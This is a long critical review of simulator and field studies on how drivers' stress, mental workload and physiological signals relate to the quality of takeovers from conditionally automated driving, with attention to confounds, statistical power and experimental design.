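Du, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, recorded heart, skin and eye signals before and during takeovers. In their study, 102 university students did a 1-back or 2-back task on a tablet for about 90 seconds while a simulated car drove itself. The car then issued a takeover request, with a time budget of four or seven seconds and either no oncoming traffic or 15 oncoming vehicles per kilometre. The events included a cyclist ahead, roadworks and a sensor failure on a bend. Each student did eight takeovers, and 683 of the 816 were usable after exclusions for motion sickness and faulty equipment.

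During the automated stretch, drivers had lower heart rate variability with the 2-back than with the 1-back, but task difficulty explained only about 1% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Drivers also had a narrower spread of gaze and spent less time looking at the road with the 2-back, and for each of these measures task difficulty explained about 16% of the variation left unexplained by the other factors. The number of blinks did not change significantly. Gaze was the most sensitive signal, perhaps partly because the 2-back kept drivers' eyes on the tablet.

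After the request, the signals responded to the time budget and the traffic, each on its own schedule:

| Signal | Difference between conditions | Seconds after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Blinks | Fewer with a 4 s budget than with 7 s | 2 to 4 |
| Skin conductance | Larger bursts with a 4 s budget than with 7 s | 5 to 9 |
| Heart rate | Sped up in more takeovers in heavy traffic than in light | About 12 to 27 |

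Drivers reacted after 2.3 seconds on average. The difference in skin conductance appeared only after a car with a four-second time budget would have reached the hazard, and the difference in heart rate appeared after both time budgets had run out. By then, the signals could reflect the manoeuvre and its outcome as well as the driver's state beforehand.

The n-back level had no significant effect on any of these signals after the takeover request sounded. The extra load may have disappeared when drivers stopped the task, or the effect of the emergency may have masked it.

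Du and colleagues interpret the larger skin responses under the four-second budget as stress because drivers with larger responses also had more negative facial expressions, but this correlation was weak (−0.16 at its strongest). Heart rate, skin conductance and blinks were also nearly unrelated to how well drivers thought they had taken over (correlations between −0.06 and 0). The paper does not compare the signals with measures of the driving itself, so it cannot show whether any of them predicts a safe takeover.

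### One signal, several states

Du and colleagues interpreted the narrower gaze during the 2-back task as a sign of both higher cognitive load and lower situation awareness. Both interpretations are reasonable, but if one number is used to measure both states, no analysis can separate their effects on safety. The meaning of a narrower gaze also depends on whether the driver or the automation is driving. In manual driving, a driver's gaze narrows towards the road ahead under cognitive load, whereas the drivers in this study looked at the road less.

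People blink less when they have a lot to look at and more when they are thinking hard. Nilsson and colleagues gave 63 drivers a spoken n-back task while they drove a simulator manually, and the average blink rate rose from 29 a minute without the task to 35 with the 2-back. If a driver is thinking hard about a busy road, the two effects might cancel out and leave the blink rate unchanged.

Heart rate is the most ambiguous measure. It rises with mental effort, fear, anger, and physical movement such as sitting up and grabbing the wheel. An unexpected sound can briefly slow it. Du and colleagues suggest that drivers' hearts sped up more often in heavy traffic because the drivers were shutting out surplus information, an interpretation that goes back to theories from the 1960s. But the drivers may instead have been more frightened or working harder.

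Heart rate is also slow to settle. In Melnicuk and colleagues' study, 38 drivers had a planned, non-emergency handover with a ten-second countdown. Their average heart rate still took 20 seconds of manual driving to level off, and RMSSD took 23 seconds. The settling time for heart rate ranged from 15 to 36 seconds across conditions and did not rise consistently with the earlier n-back level. An average taken over the first 30 seconds after a takeover request will therefore combine responses to the alarm and the manoeuvre with the recovery.

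Heart rate differs much more between people than between levels of cognitive load. In Nilsson and colleagues' experiment, it averaged 64.9 beats a minute when people were just driving, 67.3 with the 1-back and 69.0 with the 2-back. The standard deviation was about 10, so you can infer almost nothing about what a driver is doing from a single reading of 69. Practice also lowered heart rate during the n-back tasks, by nearly one beat a minute each time drivers repeated a traffic scenario. Over four repetitions, that adds up to slightly more than the difference between just driving and doing the 1-back.

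### How well do the measures agree?

Instruments used to measure workload may not all measure the same thing, because their readings do not always rise and fall together. Lohani and colleagues recorded heart rate, RMSSD, EEG alpha, and response speed and hit rate on the detection response task for 71 drivers on real highways in four partially automated cars. Each measure was fairly repeatable from one drive to the next, with reliabilities from 0.62 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But heart rate had almost no correlation with alpha (0.09) or with detection response time (−0.01) across each person's drives. A single common factor accounted for about 36% of the variation in the combined scores, compared with 67% for several factors.

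Slower button presses went with stronger alpha (0.19), one of the few significant links between different instruments. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if slower presses and weaker alpha both indicate load. Drowsiness could explain it, since it tends to strengthen alpha and slow people down.

Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) also found little agreement between workload measures in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, even though they deliberately varied task difficulty. Ordinary highway driving may not vary enough in difficulty to reveal much agreement. They gave 150 people four military monitoring tasks and recorded brain, heart and eye signals along with self-ratings. Several measures responded to the differences between tasks, and each was reliable by itself, but the analysis found no general workload factor. The closest was a link between heart rate variability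 and oxygen in the frontal cortex when people moved from low to high workload, which the researchers tentatively labelled effort. They advise particular caution when judging an individual's workload. Two experiments that both report an effect of "workload" may therefore have measured different things.

Nilsson and colleagues argue that mental load has several components, so researchers should record many signals and look for patterns. In their data, heart rate distinguished between levels of the n-back memory task but not between three traffic scenarios, while pupil size distinguished both. A rise in both signals would suggest load from the memory task, and a change in pupil size alone would suggest something about the road. However, brightness may explain some of the pupil differences between scenarios, because pupils shrink in brighter light and only one scenario crossed an open field.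 *Objective Assessment of Cognitive Workload in Surgery*, a systematic review, found that combining types of sensor detected changes in workload more often than using one type. But it judged success against self-ratings such as NASA-TLX, so any flaws in those ratings also affect this finding.

The other common remedy is to subtract a personal baseline, the driver's usual reading, and analyse the change. This removes the large differences between people, but the result depends on the baseline chosen. Du and colleagues subtracted heart rate during the n-back task from heart rate during the takeover. In the takeovers where heart rate fell, it had started at 90 to 92 beats a minute on average, compared with 81 to 82 where it rose. Some of this difference is chance, since an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. With this baseline, a driver who is already tense before the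 warning may also show a smaller rise than a calm one, even if both are equally stressed during the takeover.

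## Does a stressed driver take over less safely?

In a widely cited simulator study, drivers whose heart rate rose more after the takeover request took over less well. The study found no significant link between how stressed drivers seemed before the request and how well they took over. Other researchers have deliberately stressed or upset drivers beforehand and found effects on some measures of takeover quality but not others.

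### One indicator out of six

In *Evaluating the impacts of situational awareness and mental stress on takeover performance*, Agrawal and Peeta put 134 people through successive runs in a driving simulator. They assessed situation awareness with an eye tracker and stress with heart recordings. The outcome was their combined score, TOPI. Normalised heart rate is heart rate rescaled to account for differences in people's usual levels.

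| Indicator | When they measured it | Meant to show | Effect on TOPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-road glance rate | Automated driving | Situation awareness | Not significant |
| Road attention ratio | Automated driving | Situation awareness | Not significant |
| Normalised heart rate | Just before the request | Stress | Not significant |
| Heart rate variability | Just before the request | Stress | Not significant |
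| Change in normalised heart rate | After the request | Change in stress | Lower score with a larger rise |
| Change in heart rate variability | After the request | Change in stress | Not significant |

One significant result out of six is weaker evidence than one out of one. At the usual 5% threshold, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If none of the indicators had any real connection with TOPI, and the tests were independent of one another:

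chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

The abstract gives neither a p-value nor the size of the effect, so readers can't tell whether the heart rate result would still be significant after a correction for six tests.

The five null results are not strong evidence either. Heart rate variability is unreliable over the few seconds of a takeover, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. Heart rate may also be a poor guide to stress while the car is driving itself. *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress*, a meta-analysis, found that stress raised heart rate by 0.47 standard deviations in manual driving but by only 0.09 in fully autonomous driving. The second figure comes from just 44 people, and its confidence interval (−0.33 to 0.51) includes the first. Still, a stressed driver's heart rate may barely rise while the car is driving itself, in which case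 Agrawal and Peeta's measures before the takeover request would have missed the stress.

Drivers' awareness and stress before the takeover request changed significantly over successive runs, but the change in their stress after the request did not differ significantly between runs. Drivers may have got used to the simulator but not to the alarm.

### A broader claim in later work

Liang and colleagues summarise the study differently. They say Agrawal and Peeta found that higher mental stress worsened collision risk, response intensity and trajectory quality, while awareness had no significant effect on any of them.

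This goes beyond the result, because a lower TOPI score does not show which of those aspects got worse. The summary also leaves out the timing of the stress. "Higher mental stress" would naturally include a driver who had been anxious for the past ten minutes, but neither heart measure taken before the takeover request had a significant effect.

If stress in general led to bad takeovers, a car that detected a tense driver could issue the takeover request earlier. If only the jump in heart rate after the request predicts a bad takeover, the car can't detect the problem until it has already issued the request, and it can then do little except brake or steer for the driver.

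### Drowsy drivers in the same simulator

Agrawal and Peeta's companion paper, *Evaluating the impacts of driver's pre-warning cognitive state on takeover performance*, used EEG to estimate the mental state of 118 participants before the takeover request. According to Agrawal, whose doctoral thesis includes both analyses, the EEG data come from the same set of simulator experiments as the heart and eye measures. Agreement between the two papers would therefore not count as replication.

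When EEG recordings suggested fatigue, drowsiness, passive attention or low alertness, older drivers had lower TOPI scores and more experienced drivers had higher ones. These results indicate which drivers cope better in those states, but they do not establish that a tired driver scores lower than the same driver when alert. Age and experience also tend to rise together, so for a typical older driver they have opposite effects on the score.

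Even so, the result may explain why heart rate before the request predicted nothing. Drowsy drivers with slow hearts and very tense drivers with fast hearts may both take over badly, and a linear analysis would miss that pattern.

Drivers also did worse when a takeover was new to them. The rise in stress after the request did not differ significantly between runs, so a larger rise in heart rate does not seem to explain why the first takeovers were worse.

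Some warnings made the takeover mandatory, while others left it to the driver. Most drivers intervened even when they did not have to, and did so poorly, but mandatory warnings lowered TOPI scores further. Drivers may well find a mandatory takeover more alarming than an optional one. If so, mandatory warnings would produce both faster heart rates and lower scores, even if heart rate had no influence on the driving. The EEG analysis accounted for the type of warning, and a heart rate analysis would have to do the same before anyone could attribute the low scores to stress.

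### Did the stress come first?

A rise in heart rate after the takeover request may be a result of the bad takeover. A driver with a seven-second time budget might look up late and start braking after 5.5 seconds, with barely enough room left to stop. The fight-or-flight response takes time to raise heart rate, so much of the rise comes when the driver is already braking and close to the obstacle. This driver's heart is racing because the takeover is going badly, and the effort of steering and braking hard raises heart rate further.

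Some of the rise in heart rate can come sooner, through the nerves that normally slow the heart. A rise in the first second or two, before the driver has touched a control, could not result from the manoeuvre, so researchers could learn something by separating it from the later rise.

A dangerous scene could also cause both the arousal and the poor driving. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence of this in *Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Takeovers in Different Scenarios*, because they chose the scenes. Forty students did a 2-back memory task in a simulated car until the car signaled them to take over. Half had to change lanes to avoid an obstacle, such as a stranded vehicle, and half had to keep their lane on a bend, for instance after a sensor failure. Each student took over both in town at 35 mph and on a highway at 60 mph.

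The car always issued its takeover request 100 metres before the obstacle or bend. This left drivers 3.73 seconds at highway speed and 6.39 seconds in town, so obstacles were harder to avoid on the highway. Bends were easier to follow there because they were gentler, with a radius of 600 metres compared with 300 in town.

Skin conductance, a measure of arousal, followed the same pattern as the harshness of the driving:

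| Scenario | Average skin conductance activity (microsiemens) | Average peak acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Bend on the highway | 0.21 | 2.70 |
| Obstacle in town | 0.29 | 3.44 |
| Bend in town | 0.31 | 3.79 |
| Obstacle on the highway | 0.43 | 6.56 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.97. Four averages are too few to take that figure literally, but the order is the same in both. The experimenters set the urgency of each event, and both arousal and harshness followed from it. Someone who pooled these takeovers without knowing about the scenarios would attribute the rougher handling to the drivers' arousal.

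Collision risk was also higher on the highway. When drivers had to avoid an obstacle, the average minimum time to collision was 1.63 seconds in town and 0.41 seconds on the highway. Four of the five crashes happened on the highway. The averages exclude the crashes, so they understate the danger.

The physics of stopping accounts for much of the difference between town and highway. Drivers reacted to obstacles after 2.05 seconds in town and 1.78 seconds on the highway, which was not a significant difference. To stop in the remaining distance, they would have had to brake at about 1.8 m/s² in town and 6.9 m/s² on the highway. Most of them changed lanes and did not need to stop, but the braking required to stop would have been the same for a calm driver.

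Higher arousal did not accompany every kind of poor driving. Drivers held their lane position less steadily on the highway overall, including on the bends, where they were calmest. Du and colleagues measured skin conductance from the takeover request until the driver switched the automation back on, so some of the arousal may have come from the manoeuvre itself. In that case, the scene caused harsh driving, which caused part of the arousal, and stress need not have impaired anyone's driving.

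The earlier n-back experiment by Du and colleagues supports this, since heavier traffic and shorter time budgets each raised a sign of arousal after the takeover request. The scene can therefore produce a result like Agrawal and Peeta's even if stress contributes nothing. This does not prove that the scene explains their result, because their scenes may have varied less than those in Du's experiment.

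In a study by Azimi and colleagues, 38 drivers met either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a crashed car in the left-hand lane. With no other task beforehand, drivers needed about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and fewer than 9 to deal with the crash, and they braked harder for the pedestrian (3.3 m/s² on average, against 2.1). Yet neither skin conductance nor heart rate variability differed significantly between the two hazards, which appears to contradict the previous finding. This is probably because the researchers measured both signals before drivers saw the hazard. By their description, they calculated the signals over stretches of automated driving, and for heart rate variability they discarded the last five seconds.

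Comparing drivers in the same scene reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A driver who brakes late still has more reason to be frightened than one who brakes early, and the delay might come from holding a phone or a moment's confusion rather than stress.

### Upsetting drivers before the request

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by inducing stress before the car requests a takeover. The takeover then cannot have caused that stress, and if experimenters choose at random which drivers to stress, those drivers will face scenes no more dangerous, on average, than the others do.

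The most direct attempt to answer this question is Liu's thesis, *Acute stress and takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, which the University of Nottingham accepted in July 2026. Liu put 30 people under no, low or high stress in a simulator, on both a highway and urban roads. Their answers to a standard questionnaire on current anxiety differed significantly between the three levels, so the procedure worked as intended.

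High stress impaired lane keeping on both highways and urban roads. It also made people drive more conservatively on the highway, but had no clear effect on the other measures on urban roads. This is better evidence of harm than a correlation with heart rate, but the harm is limited to lane keeping, which is narrower than the claim in Liang and colleagues' summary. Driving more conservatively might even reduce the risk of a collision, provided the driver isn't so cautious that the traffic behind has to brake.

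The result also depends on how Liu induced stress, which the abstract does not describe. Laboratory stressors often involve tasks such as timed mental arithmetic, which add workload as well as stress. If a driver is still thinking about the arithmetic when the takeover request sounds, poor lane keeping may be due to that workload rather than to stress.

Liu then trained three kinds of machine-learning model to recognise stress from the heart and skin recordings, testing each on a person whose data was not in its training set. The best was right 88% of the time. The most informative signals were the spread of heart rate, the average skin conductance and its slowly changing background level. Liu compared stressed driving with unstressed automated driving rather than with sitting still in a quiet room, which makes the test more realistic. But the 88% is the accuracy for recognising stress created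 by an experimenter, not for predicting a bad takeover.

*Examining the Effects of Emotional Valence and Arousal on Takeover Performance* describes an experiment in which 32 students watched two four-minute film clips intended to make them sad, angry, happy or calm. The clips ranged from a shooting in *Schindler's List* to footage of trees and flowers. Near the end, the car gave them four seconds to avoid a hazard such as a cyclist or roadworks. The researchers separated arousal from valence (how pleasant the feeling was). Stress combines high arousal with unpleasant feelings.

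| Feeling | Takeover time (s) | Peak acceleration (m/s²) | Minimum time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant, low arousal | 1.88 | 6.56 | 0.98 |
| Unpleasant, high arousal | 1.69 | 6.14 | 0.77 |
| Pleasant, low arousal | 1.79 | 5.85 | 0.72 |
| Pleasant, high arousal | 1.88 | 3.95 | 0.67 |

Pleasant feelings were associated with significantly lower peak acceleration (p = 0.04) and less jerk. Arousal had no significant effect on any measure, though peak acceleration tended to be lower when arousal was high (p = 0.08). If agitation alone made people drive roughly, one would expect the opposite.

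Minimum time to collision did not differ significantly either. On average, the happiest and most excited drivers had the gentlest takeovers but the shortest times to collision. The researchers suggest that people in a bad mood brake abruptly, which is uncomfortable but keeps the car further from the obstacle. There is thus only thin evidence that a bad mood makes a takeover harsher without making a collision more likely, and the time-to-collision figures exclude the five takeovers that ended in crashes.

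The researchers acknowledge another weakness in the experiment. The analysis used students' ratings of their feelings about the films, but students gave these ratings only after the takeover, so the takeover could have influenced them. For example, someone who had just narrowly missed a cyclist might remember the film as more unpleasant than it was. Comparing students by the film they were assigned would avoid this problem.

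*Differences in driver takeover performance and physiological responses in conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports physiological signals recorded before the takeover request, so the manoeuvre could not have influenced them. Forty-two drivers watched upsetting clips and filled in personality questionnaires. Emotional instability was significantly related to their heart rate and brain rhythms before the request, and to how well they controlled the car's sideways movement afterwards. But every driver saw upsetting clips, so the study compares drivers with different personalities, not stressed drivers with unstressed ones. Experimenters also can't assign personality, so the less emotionally stable drivers may have had less experience or different driving habits.

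Liu's experiment and the personality study both found effects on steering or lane keeping, while the film experiment did not test lane keeping. Stress might mostly affect fine control, but the pattern might also be a coincidence, since the three experiments used different stressors, events and measures of quality.

### Changing only the alarm

None of these experiments tests the stress that begins with the takeover request, where Agrawal and Peeta found their effect. *Investigating the effect of auditory takeover request signals frequency on drivers* (Hu and Hu, 2024) came closer by keeping the task the same and varying the alarm. Sixteen people heard beeps separated by 1, 0.5 or 0.2 seconds and had to take over immediately and change lanes. The researchers estimated stress from heart and skin signals in the ten seconds after the alarm began.

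Faster beeps caused more stress. The relationship fitted Stevens's power law, a formula that psychologists use to relate the strength of a stimulus to the strength of the response:

response = k × (stimulus)ᵃ

Here k and a are constants estimated from the data. Under this law, each doubling of the beep rate multiplies the stress by the same factor.

The rate of the beeps had no significant effect on takeover performance. Stress did not correlate with takeover time or with the time drivers took to process information. The paper's highlights report a correlation between stress and how fast drivers turned the wheel, but its abstract reports no significant correlation.

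This is the most relevant test of whether sudden stress at the moment of the request does harm, because it varied the alarm and kept the road the same. But it had only 16 participants. Even if each of them heard all three alarms, the test would have had only an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect, and it could easily have missed a moderate one. Faster beeps are also a signal to hurry, and any benefit from hurrying could hide some harm from stress.

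### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would randomly assign drivers to stress before the takeover request, then give them all the same event and time budget. *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers* describes a possible starting point. Half the participants drove with a stranger in the passenger seat, which was meant to cause social stress, and half drove alone. Beforehand, half of each group listened to a guided meditation and half to a Sherlock Holmes story. They then met repeated roadworks during a ten-minute drive. Including meditation is useful because if a stressor makes takeovers worse and relaxation reverses the effect, stress becomes a more convincing explanation than some other property of the stressor.

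A stranger in the car might also distract the driver, however. To separate stress from workload, researchers could give two groups the same mental arithmetic and try to make one group more stressed by having an examiner criticise its answers, while nobody listens to the other group. Drivers should rate their stress before the takeover request, so that a bad takeover can't affect their ratings.

The outcomes would need to include minimum time to collision, peak braking and steering, and the car's path, each reported separately from any combined score. Researchers should also report the results with and without adjusting for when the driver first acted. If stressed drivers do worse than unstressed drivers only because they start late, the difference will disappear after the adjustment. That would mean stress does harm by delaying the driver's response, not that it is harmless.

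Randomly assigning drivers to conditions before the request still wouldn't explain the jump in heart rate afterwards, because researchers can't randomly assign the jump itself. One option is a larger version of Hu and Hu's experiment. Another is to sound the alarm on an empty road, where there is nothing to avoid, and record how much each driver's heart rate rises. If the drivers who react most strongly to this harmless alarm also do worst in a separate emergency, neither the danger nor the manoeuvre can explain their reaction. Temperament or inexperience still could, so the test would show more about whether the reaction predicts poor takeovers than whether it causes them.

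These studies need more drivers than most researchers have recruited. The first takeover is the most informative, because surprise wears off and every collision in Louw and colleagues' fog experiment happened in the driver's first critical event. If researchers use only each driver's first takeover, they need about 63 drivers in each group to detect a moderate difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power, and about 175 to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. To detect a doubling of the crash rate from 1% to 2%, they would need about 2,300 in each group, so they will have to make the event much harder or rely on near misses.

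## Does mental workload before the request make the takeover worse?

Experimenters can induce workload by giving drivers a task before the takeover request. Purely mental tasks sometimes delayed drivers, by about half a second in one case, but seldom brought the car closer to a collision or made drivers brake or steer harder. Tasks that took drivers' eyes off the road or occupied their hands did more harm.

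### A harder memory task, much the same driving

*Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time, and Traffic Density* (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used almost the same design as the experiment with 102 students, but reported how the drivers drove. Eighty students did 640 takeovers in total, each after a 1-back or 2-back task on a tablet mounted in the car. The time budget was four or seven seconds, and oncoming traffic was either absent or heavy. No other vehicles travelled in the driver's direction, so unlike in many other experiments, heavy traffic never blocked the escape route.

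The table averages the results for each condition across the others.

| Measure | 1-back | 2-back | 4 s budget | 7 s budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated readiness (0–100) | 76.5 | 69.4 | 70.3 | 75.6 |
| Time until eyes on road (s) | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Takeover time (s) | 2.24 | 2.30 | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| Minimum time to collision (s) | 2.18 | 2.15 | 1.34 | 2.99 |
| Peak acceleration (m/s²) | 2.93 | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.51 |

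With the 2-back, drivers felt less ready and looked up a quarter of a second later, and both differences were significant. But they began to steer or brake at about the same time as with the easier task, and the harder task had no significant effect on minimum time to collision, peak acceleration, jerk or position on the road. The abstract says that drivers with a high load performed worse, but they were only slower to look up.

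The paper found no effect of the harder task on collision risk, and any average effect was probably small. A rough calculation from the paper's standard errors suggests that the harder task changed the average minimum time to collision by no more than about 0.3 seconds in either direction, while three more seconds of time budget increased it by 1.6 seconds. These averages exclude takeovers that ended in a collision, so they could miss an effect on the worst takeovers.

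The harder task delayed drivers in looking up mainly in heavy traffic, where they took 0.92 seconds after the 1-back and 1.32 seconds after the 2-back. Du and colleagues suggest that drivers with the easier task had enough attention left to keep checking a busy road. If so, workload affected how drivers prepared for the request, but they made up the lost time before touching the controls.

The harder memory task did little more harm than the easier one, but because the experiment had no group without a task, it can't show whether the easier task did any harm.

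### Thinking can delay the first action

The best experiment comparing a mental task with no task is reported in *Effect of Obstacle Type and Cognitive Task on Situation Awareness* (Meteier, Capallera and colleagues, 2023). 88 young drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself for 20 minutes at 53 km/h. Half counted backwards aloud in twos from 3,645, and the other half just watched the road. The counting didn't require eyes or hands, so any difference between the groups should come from the mental effort or the talking.

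The car issued four takeover requests, each seven seconds before it would reach a deer, a traffic cone, a frog or a drinks can. Drivers who were counting took over after 3.59 seconds on average, and the others after 2.97. The two groups did not differ significantly in their largest steering angle, their ratings of their situation awareness, or how soon they pressed a button to signal that they had understood the situation. Counting may therefore have delayed drivers' decision or action rather than their understanding, although the button press shows only when they thought they had understood.

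The size of the delay is uncertain. The researchers told drivers to take over only if the obstacle could do damage, and many did not take over for the frog and the can. Based on the reported statistics, the analysis of takeover time apparently included only 36 of the 88 drivers. The paper also gives the same two averages, 3.59 and 2.97 seconds, for moving and static obstacles, so one pair may be a copying error. In their discussion, Meteier and colleagues put the effect of counting at half a second.

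Whether a half-second delay matters depends on the time budget. At 53 km/h, a driver who starts braking three seconds into a seven-second budget has to brake at 1.8 m/s² to stop in time. Starting at 3.5 seconds raises that to 2.1 m/s², which is still gentle. With a four-second budget, the same delay would raise the braking needed from 7.4 to 14.7 m/s², more than a car can achieve. This assumes that drivers react no faster when they have less time, as was the case in Du and colleagues' experiment, which compared four-second and seven-second budgets.

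A phone conversation before the request seems to delay the takeover less than heavy traffic does. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues list takeover times from an experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which younger and older drivers had seven seconds to take over, with or without a phone conversation beforehand. Averaged over the age groups and traffic levels, the conversation added about 0.15 seconds. Going from light to heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds.

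The kind of thinking may matter too. In *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures*, Wang, Shi and colleagues gave 42 drivers three kinds of mental task: the n-back, counting down from 3,000 in threes or fives, and working out which way a traveller would be facing after following spoken directions. Each driver did 21 takeovers, each with a time budget of ten seconds, to leave the motorway, get past an accident or slow down for fog.

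After each takeover, drivers rated their workload from 1 to 21. Higher ratings went with longer takeover times. The increase per point was 0.07 seconds larger for the arithmetic task than for the memory task (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12). That difference would be about 0.7 seconds for a ten-point rise.

Higher ratings were also associated with gentler driving. For each additional point, speed after the takeover was 0.21 m/s lower and sideways acceleration was 0.02 m/s² lower. Steering angle, lengthwise acceleration and lane position were not significantly related to the ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that drivers with little spare capacity compensated by driving more cautiously, much as Fuller's model predicts.

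These results are weaker evidence of causation than the design suggests. The researchers assigned the tasks, but they analysed ratings that drivers gave after the takeover, and a slow or awkward takeover could have raised those ratings. Their statistical model, as described, also omits the type of event. Fog requires drivers to slow down and probably feels demanding, so high ratings could coincide with low speeds even if workload had no effect.

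### A pedestrian or a crashed car

Azimi and colleagues' experiment with the pedestrian and the crashed car also compared the effect of the task with the effect of the hazard. Each driver met each hazard once with no task, once after a spoken 2-back task and once after a conversation. The table shows the estimated task effects for the pedestrian event and the estimated hazard effect for drivers with no task, with 95% confidence intervals.

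| Measure | Conversation vs no task | 2-back vs no task | Crash vs pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of manoeuvre (s) | −0.4 (−2.8 to 2.0) | 0.1 (−2.4 to 2.5) | −6.5 (−8.9 to −4.1) |
| Average braking (m/s²) | 0.05 (−0.54 to 0.63) | 0.31 (−0.29 to 0.90) | −1.20 (−1.81 to −0.59) |
| Variation in braking (m/s²) | 0.31 (−0.05 to 0.67) | 0.20 (−0.16 to 0.57) | −0.94 (−1.32 to −0.56) |
| Separate braking actions | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.39) | 0.00 (−0.25 to 0.25) | −0.50 (−0.75 to −0.25) |

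Whether the hazard was a crashed car or a pedestrian clearly affected all four measures, but neither task had a clear effect on any of them. Azimi and colleagues argue that drivers had nothing more to do once they had steered around the crashed car, but had to keep watching the pedestrian and adjusting.

The tasks seemed to change how drivers braked for the crash. Braking reduced speed by a total of about 18 m/s when drivers had no task, but by only 12 or 13 m/s after a conversation or the 2-back. Drivers also varied their speed and braking less after a conversation. Where the tasks had a detectable effect, then, drivers braked less, although one might expect overloaded drivers to brake harshly. It is hard to say whether this was safer, because the researchers did not report collisions or minimum time to collision.

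The hazard effect is probably overstated. *Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same 38 drivers and confirms that the pedestrian always came before the crash. Drivers may have handled the crash better partly because they had just had practice with the pedestrian. The two hazards also differed in how predictable they were and how much time they left drivers to respond. The comparison between tasks is fairer because the study randomised their order.

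The measurements may also have been too coarse to detect a small effect of the tasks. The simulator recorded the car's movements once a second, and the researchers then smoothed the speed over several readings. A half-second delay or a brief press of the brake could be lost in such data. Hakiminejad and colleagues separately analyzed the time to the first steering or pedal input. They discuss conversation as a cause of delay, but they found no significant difference between the tasks within each hazard (adjusted p-values from 0.39 to 1).

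### Busy eyes and busy hands

Many non-driving tasks occupy the eyes or hands as well as the mind. Someone editing a document on a tablet is thinking, looking away from the road and holding something, so an experiment that compares this with doing nothing cannot show which of the three makes the takeover worse.

In a 2017 experiment that Du and colleagues describe, Zeeb and colleagues tested the effect of mental load separately from that of holding a device. Drivers either read a text or proofread it, which takes more thought, on a tablet that was either handheld or mounted. Holding the tablet slowed drivers down and made their takeovers worse. Proofreading had the same effects when drivers had to steer, but made no difference when they had to brake.

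That pattern makes sense because steering round an obstacle takes thought. The driver has to check the next lane and choose when to move. Braking for something straight ahead takes much less thought, and Nilsson's explanation that the growing image of a car triggers braking automatically would apply here too. This difference might also explain some of the null results for mental load, since drivers in many experiments could simply brake.

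In a 2018 experiment by Wandtner and colleagues, which Du and colleagues also describe, drivers who did a visual task on a handheld device took over less well and crashed more often. Drivers who did a spoken n-back task performed about as well as those with no task.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have found similar effects. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) found longer takeover times when drivers were holding a device or doing a visual task. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022), which also covered takeover quality, found that non-driving tasks made takeovers worse, especially tasks that needed the same resources as driving. A 2024 meta-analysis cited by Wang and colleagues found that tasks combining looking, thinking and hand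 movements delayed drivers more than tasks that involved only looking and thinking.

However, Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Roche and colleagues in which drivers held their lane less steadily after a purely auditory task than after one that was both visual and auditory. So looking away from the road is not the only thing that matters, although most of the evidence suggests that it matters more than thinking hard.

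Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying factors affecting driver takeover time and crash risk*, trained a machine-learning model on simulator data and found that watching videos and playing games were associated with a higher crash risk. So were longer takeover times and heavier traffic. Harder braking was associated with a lower risk, which is another reason not to assume that gentle braking is safe.

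Experiments with everyday tasks are more realistic but harder to interpret. In *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 18 drivers listen to music, watch entertainment videos, or read the news and summarise it aloud. Each driver did every task once in town and once on a highway. Visual and mental demands rose together from music to news, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

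The researchers reported the differences in takeover time as effect sizes, meaning the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. After exclusions, only 12 or 13 drivers remained in each comparison:

| Comparison | Slower condition | Effect size | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town and highway | Town | 0.68 | 12 |
| Music and news | News | 0.50 | 12 |
| Music and video | Video | 0.33 | 12 |
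| Video and news | News | 0.09 | 13 |

With 12 drivers, an effect size has to exceed about 0.64 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the difference between town and highway is significant. According to the abstract, summarising the news produced the longest delays, but in town the average delay was slightly longer after videos. The researchers did not measure takeover quality.

*Safety evaluation and prediction of takeover performance in automated driving* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is sometimes cited as showing that cognitive load is a critical predictor of safety, but a predictor need not be a cause. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 simulator experiment by a team led by a Liu, possibly the same one, in which takeovers were worst after drivers had looked for errors, followed by monitoring, texting and then talking. These activities also place different demands on the eyes and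 hands, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of mental load.

### Can a driver have too little to do?

Drivers in that ranking did better after texting than after monitoring, which would be unexpected if load were always harmful. The monitoring drivers may have been underloaded, with so little to do that their attention faded.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two states that can follow: drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, and fatigue, a broader exhaustion that can come from hard mental work or from long, boring monitoring. A driver can be fatigued without being drowsy. Coyne's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Merging psychology and technology*, found that a long stretch of conditional automation significantly increased drivers' fatigue. The fatigue came in peaks with brief recoveries between them.

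Coyne also pooled earlier experiments and found that non-driving tasks raise physiological arousal during automated driving. A task might therefore keep a driver alert, but higher arousal does not guarantee a better takeover. Some evidence suggests that very low arousal makes takeovers worse. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who had been napping or watching a video reacted about as quickly as others but took over less well.

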